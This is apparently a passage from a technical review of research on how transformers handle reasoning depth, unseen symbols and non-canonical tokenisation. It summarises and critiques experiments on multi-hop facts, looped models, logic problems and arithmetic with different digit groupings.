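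Correct answers often followed faulty proofs. A check covered 100 outputs per task from a 7-billion-parameter model. On the "implies" task, 59 answers were correct, but Lean accepted every step in only 23 of those 59 outputs. The model produced no complete valid proof of a pigeonhole statement. Across all four tasks, it wrote 52 valid proofs, and each led to the right answer.

A simpler experiment suggests how written steps can help with breadth but hurt with depth. Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on several separate chains of symbols and asked whether one symbol leads to another. They trained on pairs close together on a chain and tested on pairs farther apart. The written steps list every symbol on the second symbol's chain, so the model only has to check whether the first symbol is in the list. This works equally well for near and distant pairs. Accuracy with written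 steps stayed high as the number of chains grew, while the accuracy of direct answers fell roughly with the square of that number.

The list also has a drawback. The model averages over all the symbols, so the one repeated symbol stands out less as the chain gets longer. To handle chains twice as long, a model that writes the list needs about four times the width (the number of values in each vector), while one that answers directly needs twice the width. Tong and colleagues don't claim that this explains the pigeonhole results, where many outputs never ended. Atom-Task could not have shown that problem at the same scale, because its limit was 2,048 tokens.

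## Controlled experiments on reasoning without written steps

In Atom-Task, models that answered without writing out their steps solved only about 5% of nine-step problems, partly because they had to do all the reasoning in a single pass through their layers.

### Why network depth sets a limit

Suppose a model has learned three facts: Anna's teacher is Ben, Ben's doctor is Carla, and Carla's neighbour is Dan. Someone then asks it for the neighbour of the doctor of Anna's teacher. The model can look up Carla only after some layer has produced Ben, and Dan only after a later layer has produced Carla. If only the early layers store the fact about Ben's doctor, the model can't use it, because those layers have already run by the time it produces Ben.

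Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on invented facts about 500 people, linked by 20 relations such as "teacher". The training data contained every fact, plus a sample of questions that chain two, three or four facts, or "hops". The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave over 80% accuracy on new questions with the same number of hops.

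| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million |

A model trained on one million four-hop questions scored only 6%. When Yao and colleagues allowed just one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough, so the amount of data needed depends mainly on the number of combinations. Inside the trained model, representations of the people along the chain appeared in order, from shallower to deeper layers. Yao and colleagues also argue theoretically that the number of layers has to grow with the number of hops.

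Some tasks need far fewer layers than steps. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies a task in which the model follows a trail of k jumps between positions in its input, and proves that about log₂ k layers are enough (six layers for sixteen jumps). The model can compute the next jump from every position at the same time and then combine jumps in pairs, so each further layer doubles the number of jumps covered. This doesn't work so easily for facts stored in the weights, because the model needs each answer before it can look up the next fact.

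Extra layers generally let a transformer do more, but training may not make use of them. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that deeper C-RASP programs can express more than shallower ones, and that a matching class of transformers has the same hierarchy. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tests small models on plans made of nested subgoals. Every plan has 194 tokens, however deeply nested, so length can't explain the results. In models with 2 to 12 layers, the nesting depth a model could handle in one pass depended on the nesting depth of its training plans, not on its number of layers.

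### Cellular automata with unseen rules

A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update at once by the same rule. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), the row has 20 cells, and each cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of two neighbours on each side. A rule is a table with 32 entries, so there are about 4.3 billion possible rules. The models saw ten successive rows and had to work out the rule to predict a row one to four steps later. No rule in the test set appeared in training.

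A four-layer transformer predicted the whole next row correctly 95% of the time, so it had learned to infer rules that were new to it. Models trained to predict further ahead were much less accurate, at 40% for two steps and less than 25% for three and four. Accumulating errors can't explain this drop, since two steps at 95% each would give about 90%. The input also contained enough information, because a model of the same design scored above 90% at every distance when it wrote out the intermediate rows.

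The results show that a small transformer can struggle to learn even two dependent steps in one pass. They do not show whether a model can generalise to greater depth, because the experimenters trained a separate model for each distance. Adding layers improved three-step accuracy until about 12 layers, but four-step accuracy was still poor at 16. Wider vectors made little difference. Adaptive computation time, which lets a model set how many times it repeats its computation, improved the transformer's two-step predictions but not its three- or four-step ones.

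### Nested expressions

To evaluate "not (A and (B or C))", a model has to work out the innermost brackets first. Nesting therefore adds reasoning depth, while a long expression without brackets can stay shallow. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), a small transformer trained on inputs with at most one level of brackets scored 100% on flat inputs of length 1,000, but 0% on an input of length 5 with two levels. After deeper examples were added to the training data, it could handle seven levels but could no longer handle long inputs.

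*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* (NeurIPS 2025) tests both general-purpose language models and models trained from scratch on expressions in propositional logic. Large models trained from scratch on many expressions of limited depth showed only "mild signs of depth extrapolation" and did not find compact shortcuts that would have solved the problem perfectly. General-purpose models struggled with deep nesting even when they were fine-tuned and wrote out their reasoning, because small errors spread through the chain of steps.

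Parsing the expression first and having the model evaluate one part at a time helped both kinds of model, though the results were still imperfect. Zhiyuan He's *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* proposes a similar remedy, a loop that finds a solvable part of the expression and replaces it with its value. With both methods, the model solves only shallow problems while the surrounding program handles the depth.

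### Learning that causes chain together

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested several changes on one task in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 67 million parameters from scratch on about 175,000 examples of one rule: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A typical example is "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The training chains had three to six nodes (the causes and effects), with names of one to three characters.

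One training set contained only forward chains, like the example. Another contained about three-quarters forward chains and one-quarter chains with randomly reversed links. The table shows some of the results. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Forward only, no position encoding | Mixed, no position encoding | Mixed, RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 7 nodes | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Forward chain, 15 nodes | 87% | 66% | 78% |
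| Some links reversed, 15 nodes | 53% | 73% | 71% |
| All links reversed, 6 nodes | 13% | 91% | 98% |
| Names of 8–10 characters, 6 nodes | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| Branching graph, 12 nodes | – | 64% | 68% |

The paper's text says the mixed model without position encoding has an accuracy of 0.85 on forward chains of 14 and 15 nodes, and 0.78 on chains of the same lengths with reversed links. The paper's detailed results for this model are lower, at 0.71 and 0.66 on forward chains and 0.77 and 0.73 on chains with reversed links.

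The 13% in the table is more informative than the 87%. In every forward chain, the cause appears before its effects, so a model could answer correctly by checking which name comes first. This shortcut works at any length without chaining causes. A fully reversed chain reads "B causes A. C causes B. D causes C", and the shortcut is right about A and B but wrong about every other pair. If the questions cover all pairs equally, the shortcut would score 33%, 17%, 10% and 7% on reversed chains of three to six nodes. The forward-only model scored 41%, 24%, 18% and 13%. It had probably learned something close to the shortcut, so its success on long forward chains is poor evidence that it had learned the rule.

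Training on mixed chains makes the shortcut unreliable, and the mixed models did much better on reversed links. But some of these tests are easier than they appear. Vashishtha and colleagues say that training included no fully reversed chains, yet they report about 12,000 in a related mixed training set, and random reversal would produce some in this one too. When each link in a 15-node chain has a random direction, the longest run of links in one direction is usually about four, and the training chains had up to five. That test therefore lengthens the input without adding much reasoning depth. The 15-node forward chains increase both length and depth, and accuracy on them was 66% and 78%.

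Longer names also lengthen the input, because each character in a name is a separate token. A six-node chain with long names has more tokens than a 15-node chain with short ones. This may be why the RoPE model dropped to chance accuracy on long names, while the models without position encoding did not.

The method has given mixed results on pretrained models. Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on d-separation, a rule for determining from a causal graph which variables are independent of each other. The training graphs had no dense branching, but accuracy on branching graphs still rose from 47% to 80% with five nodes and from 48% to 67% with twelve.

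Deshmukh and Gupta (2026), in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a much smaller model, on the chaining rule. The fine-tuned model answered "Yes" to every question, so it scored 100% on the test of longer chains, where "Yes" was always correct, but 2% on branching graphs. They then added a penalty for answers that contradict the graph. Their scores don't support their claim that this produced "structural understanding". The new model averaged 70.4%, compared with 70.1% for Gemma before fine-tuning. On branching graphs it scored 97.9%, slightly less than a model would get by always answering "No". On a test designed to expose shortcuts, it scored 69.8%, compared with 70.8% for the model that always answered "Yes".

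### Reusing the same layers

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it answers. This gives it more computation without more parameters, and it can run more loops in testing than in training. Looping also helps with stored facts because, in the example above, the model can look up Ben's doctor in the same layers that it used to look up Anna's teacher.

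In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models could combine facts that they had never used together. They trained models on 40,000 facts and many two-hop questions, but left 5% of the facts out of all the questions. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to combine these facts, however long it trained, but a model that ran four layers twice did. This model first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about familiar combinations of facts, and only much later learned to combine the left-out facts.

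They then tested deeper reasoning, using 200 entities and 10 relations. Models began with single facts and two-hop questions, and moved up one hop only after reaching 95% accuracy on new questions at the current depth. The best model needed over 1.3 million training steps to reach four hops, but few additional steps to reach 19, which suggests that the hard part was finding a reusable procedure.

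For a fair comparison, the researchers also trained several models on the same questions, which had at most 12 hops. Given extra loops at test time, a model trained with six loops reached 14 hops and one trained with eight reached 19. A model trained with a random number of loops, from two to eight, also reached 19. Without extra loops, the looped models struggled with questions deeper than those in training.

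Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers use as much computation per pass as two, four and six loops of the four-layer model. They learned fewer hops than the looped models and did not generalise to deeper questions at all. This is good evidence for reusing layers, but computation was matched only in training. At test time, only the looped models could use more. The ordinary models also trained on shallower questions, because they never did well enough to advance to the deeper ones.

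After enough loops, a model's confidence in the right answer falls and it may give a wrong one instead, which researchers call overthinking. Training with a random number of loops made this less severe. The results also depended on setting the initial weights so that each loop left its input unchanged at the start of training. With ordinary random initial weights, five runs of the same model behaved very differently.

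Other experiments confirm that looped models can go beyond their training depth. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a looped model trained on true-or-false expressions with one to eight levels of nesting scored over 90% at 14 levels, or about 80% after correcting for guessing. One looped design in *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) could simulate a cellular automaton to depth 60 every time it was trained. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves limits for a graph task on how much harder a test problem can be than the training problems and on when extra loops do harm.

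### How looped models keep track, and when they skip steps

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied the internal workings of two kinds of looped model trained on chains of up to 11 hops. One keeps the current entity at the position where it will give its answer, and each loop applies the next relation to it. The other, based on Kohli and colleagues' design, passes the entity along the sequence from one relation to the next. When they replaced an entity inside either model with a different one, the later steps usually changed to match. This also happened on chains longer than those used in training, so the models were reusing a learned step.

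Both kinds of model eventually failed because their internal records deteriorated, and neither reliably recovered from its mistakes. In the first kind, accuracy on hops 12 to 19 was 5.5% on inputs of length 30. Replacing the vector at the answer position with the one from a length-20 version of the same problem raised accuracy to 83.6%. The model could still carry out the step, but the longer input had damaged the information required for it.

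A model can answer a deep question correctly without carrying out every step. In Kohli and colleagues' first dataset, models trained on up to 40 hops did well at 80. But when the researchers altered a model's internal vectors one at a time, only changes to those near the end of the chain had much effect. The last few relations were often enough to determine the answer, which can happen when a relation sends many entities to the same one and the starting point stops mattering. The researchers therefore rebuilt the dataset so that no relation sends two entities to the same one. The 19-hop result comes from this harder version.

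Liang, Jin and Pan found the same problem in arithmetic. Each step of their task multiplies a running number by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. If the modulus is 50, then multiplying by 10 and adding 1, followed by multiplying by 5 and adding 1, always gives 6, so no earlier step affects the answer. Models often generalised to longer chains when the modulus was composite, like 50, but mostly failed when it was prime and earlier steps could not be cancelled in this way. In some of the successful cases, they found little trace of the earlier intermediate results inside the model.

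### Training with more reasoning than the task needs

Ordinary test accuracy can also lead developers to use too few loops in training. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, trained looped transformers to follow four jumps between positions in a sequence. The positions visited always added up to an even number in the training problems and to an odd number in the out-of-distribution test, which also used four jumps. In-distribution accuracy was close to 100% with about two loops, while out-of-distribution accuracy kept improving up to about 44 loops.

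A small example shows why repetition could help. Suppose the correct rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0, and the training data include only the first two cases. A model that applies one function once can fit the data and send 2 anywhere. If it must apply the same function twice, checking the possible functions shows that only one fits both training cases, and it also sends 2 to 0. Three applications make things worse, because no function can then produce the correct rule, but a wrong rule can still fit the data. Xue and colleagues prove more generally that, for longer cycles, most but not all large numbers of repetitions leave only the correct rule.

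They found a similar pattern with written reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find the roots of polynomials, and varied the limit on how many tokens it could write during training. Raising the limit above 256 tokens did not improve accuracy on new polynomial problems, but accuracy on a different task, evaluating mixed arithmetic expressions, kept rising up to a limit of 4,096. This pattern held when every model could write 4,096 tokens at test time, so the difference came from training. With the smaller limits, models began to receive rewards at about the time their responses suddenly became shorter, and they ended up answering with little reasoning, which was enough for polynomials but transferred less well to arithmetic. Neither experiment tested problems deeper than those in training, so any benefit for reasoning depth is unproven.

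## Experiments on unseen symbols and changed tokenisation

Rotating @#%& takes the same single step as rotating CAKE, so a test with new symbols adds neither depth nor length. The model may still fail because training never adjusted the vectors for those symbols, a problem that also affected the noise token in the DataAlchemy prompts. Splitting CAKE into CA and KE, when training always used four single-letter tokens, instead tests an unfamiliar arrangement. The model has trained vectors for both pieces if they occurred elsewhere in training.

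### Learning a rule that ignores names

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) defined the new-symbol test using templates, which are strings with placeholders. One example is "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)", where the answer is 1 whatever names replace α and β. The model is tested on names that were not used in training. In the simplest task, it decides whether two symbols are the same (AA) or different (AB). A model that stored an answer for each training pair would have no stored answer for a new pair such as CC.

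They proved that a wide enough one-layer transformer can learn any task of this kind with a numerical answer and then give nearly correct answers for unseen names. Their limit on the error has two parts, one proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and the other to 1/√ρ, where ρ measures how varied the names are. If the most common name appears in one example in fifty, ρ is 50. A million examples that reuse the same five names would therefore not guarantee a small error. Transformers have an advantage here because attention compares tokens with one another, and identical tokens match whatever they are. Fully connected networks, an older design without attention, fail on these tasks with any amount of data.

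Copying a symbol into the answer, as in "print("dog")", was harder because the model has to output a token that was never a correct answer in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large vectors fail at this even when copying is the whole task. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, which lets a token's own vector pass through to the output, fixes the problem in theory and helped in their experiments.

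The positive theorem relies on the simplifying assumption that training changes only the final layer and leaves everything else at its random starting values. An unseen token's input vector is then as distinctive as any other. Ordinary training also changes the input vectors, including those of tokens that never appear in the training data.

### Logic problems with unseen symbols

*To See the Unseen* tests ordinary training on small logic problems. A simple one would be "If A then B. If B then C. A is true. Is C true?" The written reasoning lists the known facts, applies a rule, adds the new fact and repeats until it reaches the queried symbol or no rule gives anything new. Problems have 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules.

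The researchers trained ten-layer transformers from scratch, using a single token for each symbol. They drew the symbols from a pool of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600, and kept another 100 tokens out of training. They tested each model on 2,048 problems in three versions: with familiar symbols only, with the queried symbol replaced by an unseen one, and with every symbol replaced.

All the models did well on familiar symbols, but the standard transformer failed when even one symbol was unseen. Given the rule "if enchanting then U", where U is the unseen token, one such model wrote "if enchanting then perfect" in its reasoning steps, so it never derived U and answered "no". In other problems, models left the unseen symbol out of the list of facts. Most errors were "no" where the answer was "yes". The models had learned never to write unseen tokens, because in training they were never the right next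 token.

### How the vectors of unused tokens collapse

A second problem is that when several symbols are unseen, the model can hardly tell them apart. These models use the same vector for a token in the input and output layers, and in the output layer a token's probability depends on how well its vector matches the model's final internal vector. If a token is never the right answer, each training step pushes its vector away from those final vectors, and weight decay pulls it towards zero. All unused tokens get nearly the same updates, so their vectors become nearly identical.

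For ordinary gradient descent, the researchers proved this inequality about the vectors W_i and W_j of two unused tokens:

‖W_i(t+1) − W_j(t+1)‖ ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × ‖W_i(t) − W_j(t)‖

The double bars denote the distance between the vectors, t counts training steps, λ is the strength of weight decay and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The final internal vector has length at most r, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. Each step multiplies the distance by at most the factor in brackets, which is below one whenever r²p is smaller than λ.

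The term λη comes from weight decay, which shrinks both vectors and therefore the gap between them. The term ηr²p comes from the push away from the final vectors. This push can differ slightly between the two tokens if the model gives them different probabilities. As the model learns the training data, p approaches zero and only the shrinking from weight decay remains.

This proof probably explains only part of the collapse in the experiments. With their weight decay of 0.001 and highest learning rate of 0.0001, the most shrinkage in distance that the inequality can guarantee over 50,000 steps is about 0.5%. The vectors also collapsed without weight decay, when the inequality guarantees no shrinkage. The experiments also differed from the proof in using the AdamW training algorithm and in measuring collapse by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors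 at right angles. If two vectors both move far in the same direction, their cosine similarity rises even if the distance between them doesn't change. The shared push is therefore more likely to be the main cause, although stronger weight decay did make the collapse worse.

### Copying, freezing and resetting

The researchers tried several remedies. Copy attention adds attention heads that send the vectors of the input tokens almost directly to the output. When one of these heads attends to a token, the model is more likely to output it, even if it has never done so before. Freezing keeps all token vectors at their random starting values, which are easy to tell apart. Resetting replaces them with new random values every 100 steps.

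| Token vectors | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with one unseen symbol | Handles one unseen symbol after training on 9,600, but fails when all are unseen |
| Frozen | Generalises | Generalises better, or with fewer training symbols |
| Reset throughout training | Generalises with enough training symbols | Generalises |
| Reset for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once resets stop | Generalises except with 150 training symbols |

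Models with copy attention and normal training on 600 or 2,400 symbols could also copy an unseen symbol early on, but they later lost the ability. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar decline in language models. They replaced the noun and adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors, then checked whether a model's internal layers still distinguished the two parts of speech. Accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. They argue that the models came to rely on information stored in token vectors instead of on context. Regularly resetting the vectors prevents this by erasing what they have stored.

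Collapse explains only part of the logic results. After temporary resets ended, the unseen symbols' vectors collapsed again, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the models with copy attention could still tell them apart. Collapse also doesn't explain why freezing or resetting only the symbols' vectors worked less well than doing so for every token, which surprised the researchers.

Freezing made next-token predictions considerably worse in small models trained on ordinary web text, because a general-purpose model benefits from storing what words mean. Copy attention made predictions slightly better.

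Another approach uses training data that give symbols no fixed meaning. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of facts such as "ab = c", taken from small algebraic systems called groups. The assignment of 16 symbols to group elements changed randomly with each sequence, so the model had to work out the symbols' roles from the facts. It reached near-perfect accuracy, including on some groups absent from training, but only about 60% on problems that required chaining facts. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat tokens as variables, but it does not test whether a model can use a symbol with an untrained vector, because all 16 symbols appeared throughout training.

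### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 models includes 99 tokens reserved for developers. *To See the Unseen* reports that, in the instruction-tuned models, the average cosine similarity between these tokens was 0.78 at 1 billion parameters and 0.23 to 0.33 in the three larger sizes. For ordinary tokens, the average was below 0.1 in every size.

The researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on logic problems with 80 symbols. Accuracy reached about 90% in under 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. The test problems used the same symbols as the training problems, so this result measures learning speed, not generalisation. Collapse could explain the delay, but the model had also learned useful information about adjectives and letters in pretraining. Giving the unused tokens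 new random vectors before fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

A new variable name is usually a new sequence of familiar tokens, which avoids untrained vectors, but the sequence may be longer than those seen in training. In a smaller experiment, the same researchers spelled each symbol with letter tokens. Models trained on names of up to two, three, four or five letters could handle new names of those lengths but did worse on names one letter longer. Models trained on names of up to two or three letters often cut longer names short. This fits the drop in performance on longer node names in the causal-chain experiments.

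### A transformer that cannot depend on names

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, designed a transformer that treats all symbols alike. It processes one copy of the input for each symbol. In the copy for symbol A, one vector represents every A and a shared placeholder vector represents every other symbol. All copies go through the same weights, and some layers combine information across them. Renaming the symbols only changes the order of the copies, so the answer stays the same apart from the new names. Adding a symbol requires another copy but no new vector.

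They trained this design to find truth values that make a logical formula true. Training formulas had up to 5 symbols and 35 tokens, and test formulas had up to 10 symbols and 50 tokens. The model scored 95% on the whole test set and clearly beat an ordinary transformer trained with the larger set of symbols. On a second task, with formulas about sequences of events, it scored 90%, but the other methods did about as well. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, was tested on a smaller sample of the problems and scored 99% on the first task and 81% on the second.

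In a separate experiment, the training data contained only five symbols, renamed so that they always first appeared in the same order in the answers. An ordinary transformer trained on these data scored 42% on normal formulas, compared with 96% when trained on normal data. The new design scored 98% despite the misleading order. Randomly renaming the symbols during training raised the ordinary transformer's score to 94%, removing most of this weakness without a new architecture.

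A model can answer correctly without giving the same solution when symbols are renamed, because a formula can have many correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the ordinary test formulas, but when Işık and Li renamed the symbols in five-symbol formulas, it almost always gave a different solution, even after they reversed the renaming in its answer.

The new design needs more computation as the number of symbols grows, which would be a problem for programs with hundreds of variables. It also cannot generate a name that is absent from the input. Işık and Li used a little fine-tuning to convert ordinary transformers to a simplified version of the design, but those were small models trained for these tasks, not general language models.

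### The same text split into different tokens

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, show how a tokeniser's vocabulary can allow several splits of one word:

| Split | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Canonical | revolution |
| Another valid split | re, v, ol, ution |
| Single characters | r, e, v, o, l, u, t, i, o, n |

All three splits spell the same text, but a model normally receives only the canonical one. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models with the other kinds of split on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. The table shows how much of their original performance the models retained on average.

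| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Guessing inflates these figures on multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, random splits lowered OLMo's accuracy from 85.4% to 48.4%, so it retained 57% of its original accuracy. If guessing scores 25%, it retained only 39% of its accuracy above chance. Qwen's small losses are still good evidence that a model can read text in splits it rarely or never saw in training. Unusual splits can even help. Splitting text into single characters raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

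### What instruction tuning changes

To find out where this robustness comes from, Zheng and colleagues tested models from different stages of training on instructions split into single characters. Models that had only been pretrained produced garbled replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses.

They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and measured what share of the words in its replies were common English words. Ordinary instruction tuning gave 79%. The share was 7% without markers separating the instruction from the response, and 18% when they kept the markers but replaced the instructions with the openings of the responses. The model apparently needed to learn that a response is separate from the prompt.

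Llama-3.1-8B could recognise words in unusual splits without instruction tuning. When asked to repeat such a word, it succeeded 91% of the time before tuning and 92% afterwards. But when asked to choose which of two words was misspelled, where one was a real misspelling and the other a correct word in an unusual split, it scored 48% before and 56% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions understand the words but treat the splits as misspellings. The pretrained model imitates the supposed mistakes, while the tuned model replies in normal English. This is strong evidence about fluent replies but weaker evidence about the benchmark scores, because Zheng and colleagues did not run the 20 benchmarks on the pretrained models.

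Further fine-tuning can reduce robustness. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, using only canonical splits. Random splits then reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on random splits instead kept accuracy almost constant across different amounts of splitting, with no loss on canonical splits.

### Differences between languages

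English may be an unusually easy case, since tokenisers and training data favour it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. Compared with canonical tokenisation, random splits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score by 23.8%, and splitting text into single characters lowered it by 41.0%. The same changes lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.4% and 16.1%, and Gemma-3-12B's by 9.9% and 20.9%. Scores tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into more pieces.

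Unusual splits usually make the input longer, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one benchmark with splits at most 5% longer than the canonical ones. Accuracy barely changed in English, from 88.0% to 87.9%, but it fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. Length can't explain drops of that size. But the average drop over 24 languages was only about 3 points, less than half the drop from unrestricted random splits in any of the three models. That could be because length matters, or because a split of nearly the same length leaves most words unchanged.

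Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned a model on 1,116 English questions, each repeated 30 times in varied splits. Across all the languages, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits. The relative drop between the two was 8.5% before training and 8.6% afterwards, although they call the method an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenisation. Repeating the questions in canonical splits instead increased the drop to 9.4%. Training on varied splits therefore raised accuracy overall and preserved the model's robustness.

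### Grouping digits from the right

An unusual split can be much better for arithmetic than the canonical one. The tokenisers of Llama 3 and some GPT models cut long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. Zheng and colleagues' test includes the sum 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 849 207 991 3 | 487 727 848 2 | 133 693 583 95 |
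| From the right | 8 492 079 913 | 4 877 278 482 | 13 369 358 395 |

When the groups start from the right, each answer token comes from the two tokens in the same place, plus any carry. For the last token, 913 + 482 = 1395, so the model writes 395 and carries 1. When the groups start from the left, the last answer token is 95, the sum of 13 and 82. The 1 in 13 is part of the token 991 and the 8 in 82 is part of 848, while the 3 and the 2 are tokens of their own, so the model has to take digits out of several tokens and recombine them. This is another version of the alignment problem that Abacus embeddings solve.

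On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, grouping digits from the right raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training. This grouping is probably somewhat familiar to the model, because numbers written with commas, such as 8,492,079,913, split the same way.

In an earlier study, *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) used commas to make the tokeniser group digits from the right instead of the left. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so the familiar look of commas does not explain the gain. Separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, so the extra tokens do not explain it either.

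GPT-3.5's mistakes also suggest that token alignment affects accuracy. When the answer has as many digits as the longer number being added, grouping digits from the left lines that number up with the answer, and accuracy was similar with both groupings. When the answer was longer than both numbers, accuracy with grouping from the left fell to 8.25%. In almost all of these failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the second answer token, was wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect.

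Developers still tokenise digits differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen models among those that give every digit its own token, which avoids misaligned groups but uses more tokens per number. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the right, and cites Singh and Strouse's result.

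### Why robustness to splits does not extend to symbols

A model has many chances to learn how tokens form words. Zheng and colleagues note that GPT-2's tokeniser keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". Knowing how these tokens are spelled helps the model relate the two words. The model can't have learned a spelling or meaning for an unseen symbol, so it must rely entirely on where the symbol appears.

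Unusual splits and unseen symbols also differ in what the model has to write. After reading a word in an unusual split, a model can answer in ordinary tokens, and Zheng and colleagues found that models generally do. A logic problem with an unseen symbol requires the model to write a token it has learned to avoid. The difference can appear even when the task is only to repeat a word. Llama-3.1-8B could repeat over 90% of words in unusual splits, whereas Anand and colleagues describe earlier findings that otherwise capable models gave bizarre responses when asked to repeat a token that had barely appeared in training.

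Models can struggle to do arithmetic with rare digits even when they recognise them. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 the same arithmetic problems in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. The models could usually convert the numbers to ordinary digits, with average accuracies of 77% to 92%, but their arithmetic accuracy dropped by about 66% to 87% on average. Of the prompt changes they tried, a list matching each unfamiliar digit to its ordinary equivalent helped most.

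This test changes both the symbols and how they are split into tokens, because rarer digits often take several tokens each. Reddy and colleagues separated the two effects statistically for three of the models and 15 scripts. Each extra token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.82. After accounting for the number of tokens, changing the script multiplied the odds by between 0.03 and 0.28, depending on the script.

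## Supervised fine-tuning of pretrained models

Pretrained models start with skills that models trained from scratch lack. The first large test of whether this helps them learn a general procedure from short problems gave discouraging results. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four versions of Google's LaMDA model, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on two tasks. The first was parity. In the second, the model read a short program that sets variables to true or false and had to give the final value. The training programs had 3 to 8 operations, and the test programs had up to 19.

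All four models did almost perfectly at the training lengths. Their accuracy fell quickly on longer problems, and model size made little difference. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on programs with shuffled lines, so that it could not learn to run them in order. It did about as well on long programs as the models trained on unshuffled programs.

One version of the parity test used only 30-bit strings. The training strings had 10 to 20 ones, and the test strings had 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it. Because all the strings were the same length, untrained positions can't explain the failure. The models had apparently learned to count all the ones at once instead of tracking the parity bit by bit, and what they learned about one count did not carry over to others.

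Models fine-tuned to write out the running parity after each bit also failed on longer strings. They made mistakes even in the early steps, which they got right on short strings, so accumulated errors can't fully explain the failure. Padding the strings to equalise their lengths and distances helped only partly. But when the researchers hid every token except those needed for the next step, the models generalised perfectly. As in Spiegel and colleagues' later attention experiment, the models could carry out the step once the right tokens had been picked out for them.

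A 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model did much better without fine-tuning. Its prompt presented parity as a series of coin flips and included a few worked examples of about four flips each. The model could then follow up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. Anil and colleagues concluded that language models learn some skills better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning, "even in the presence of infinite data".

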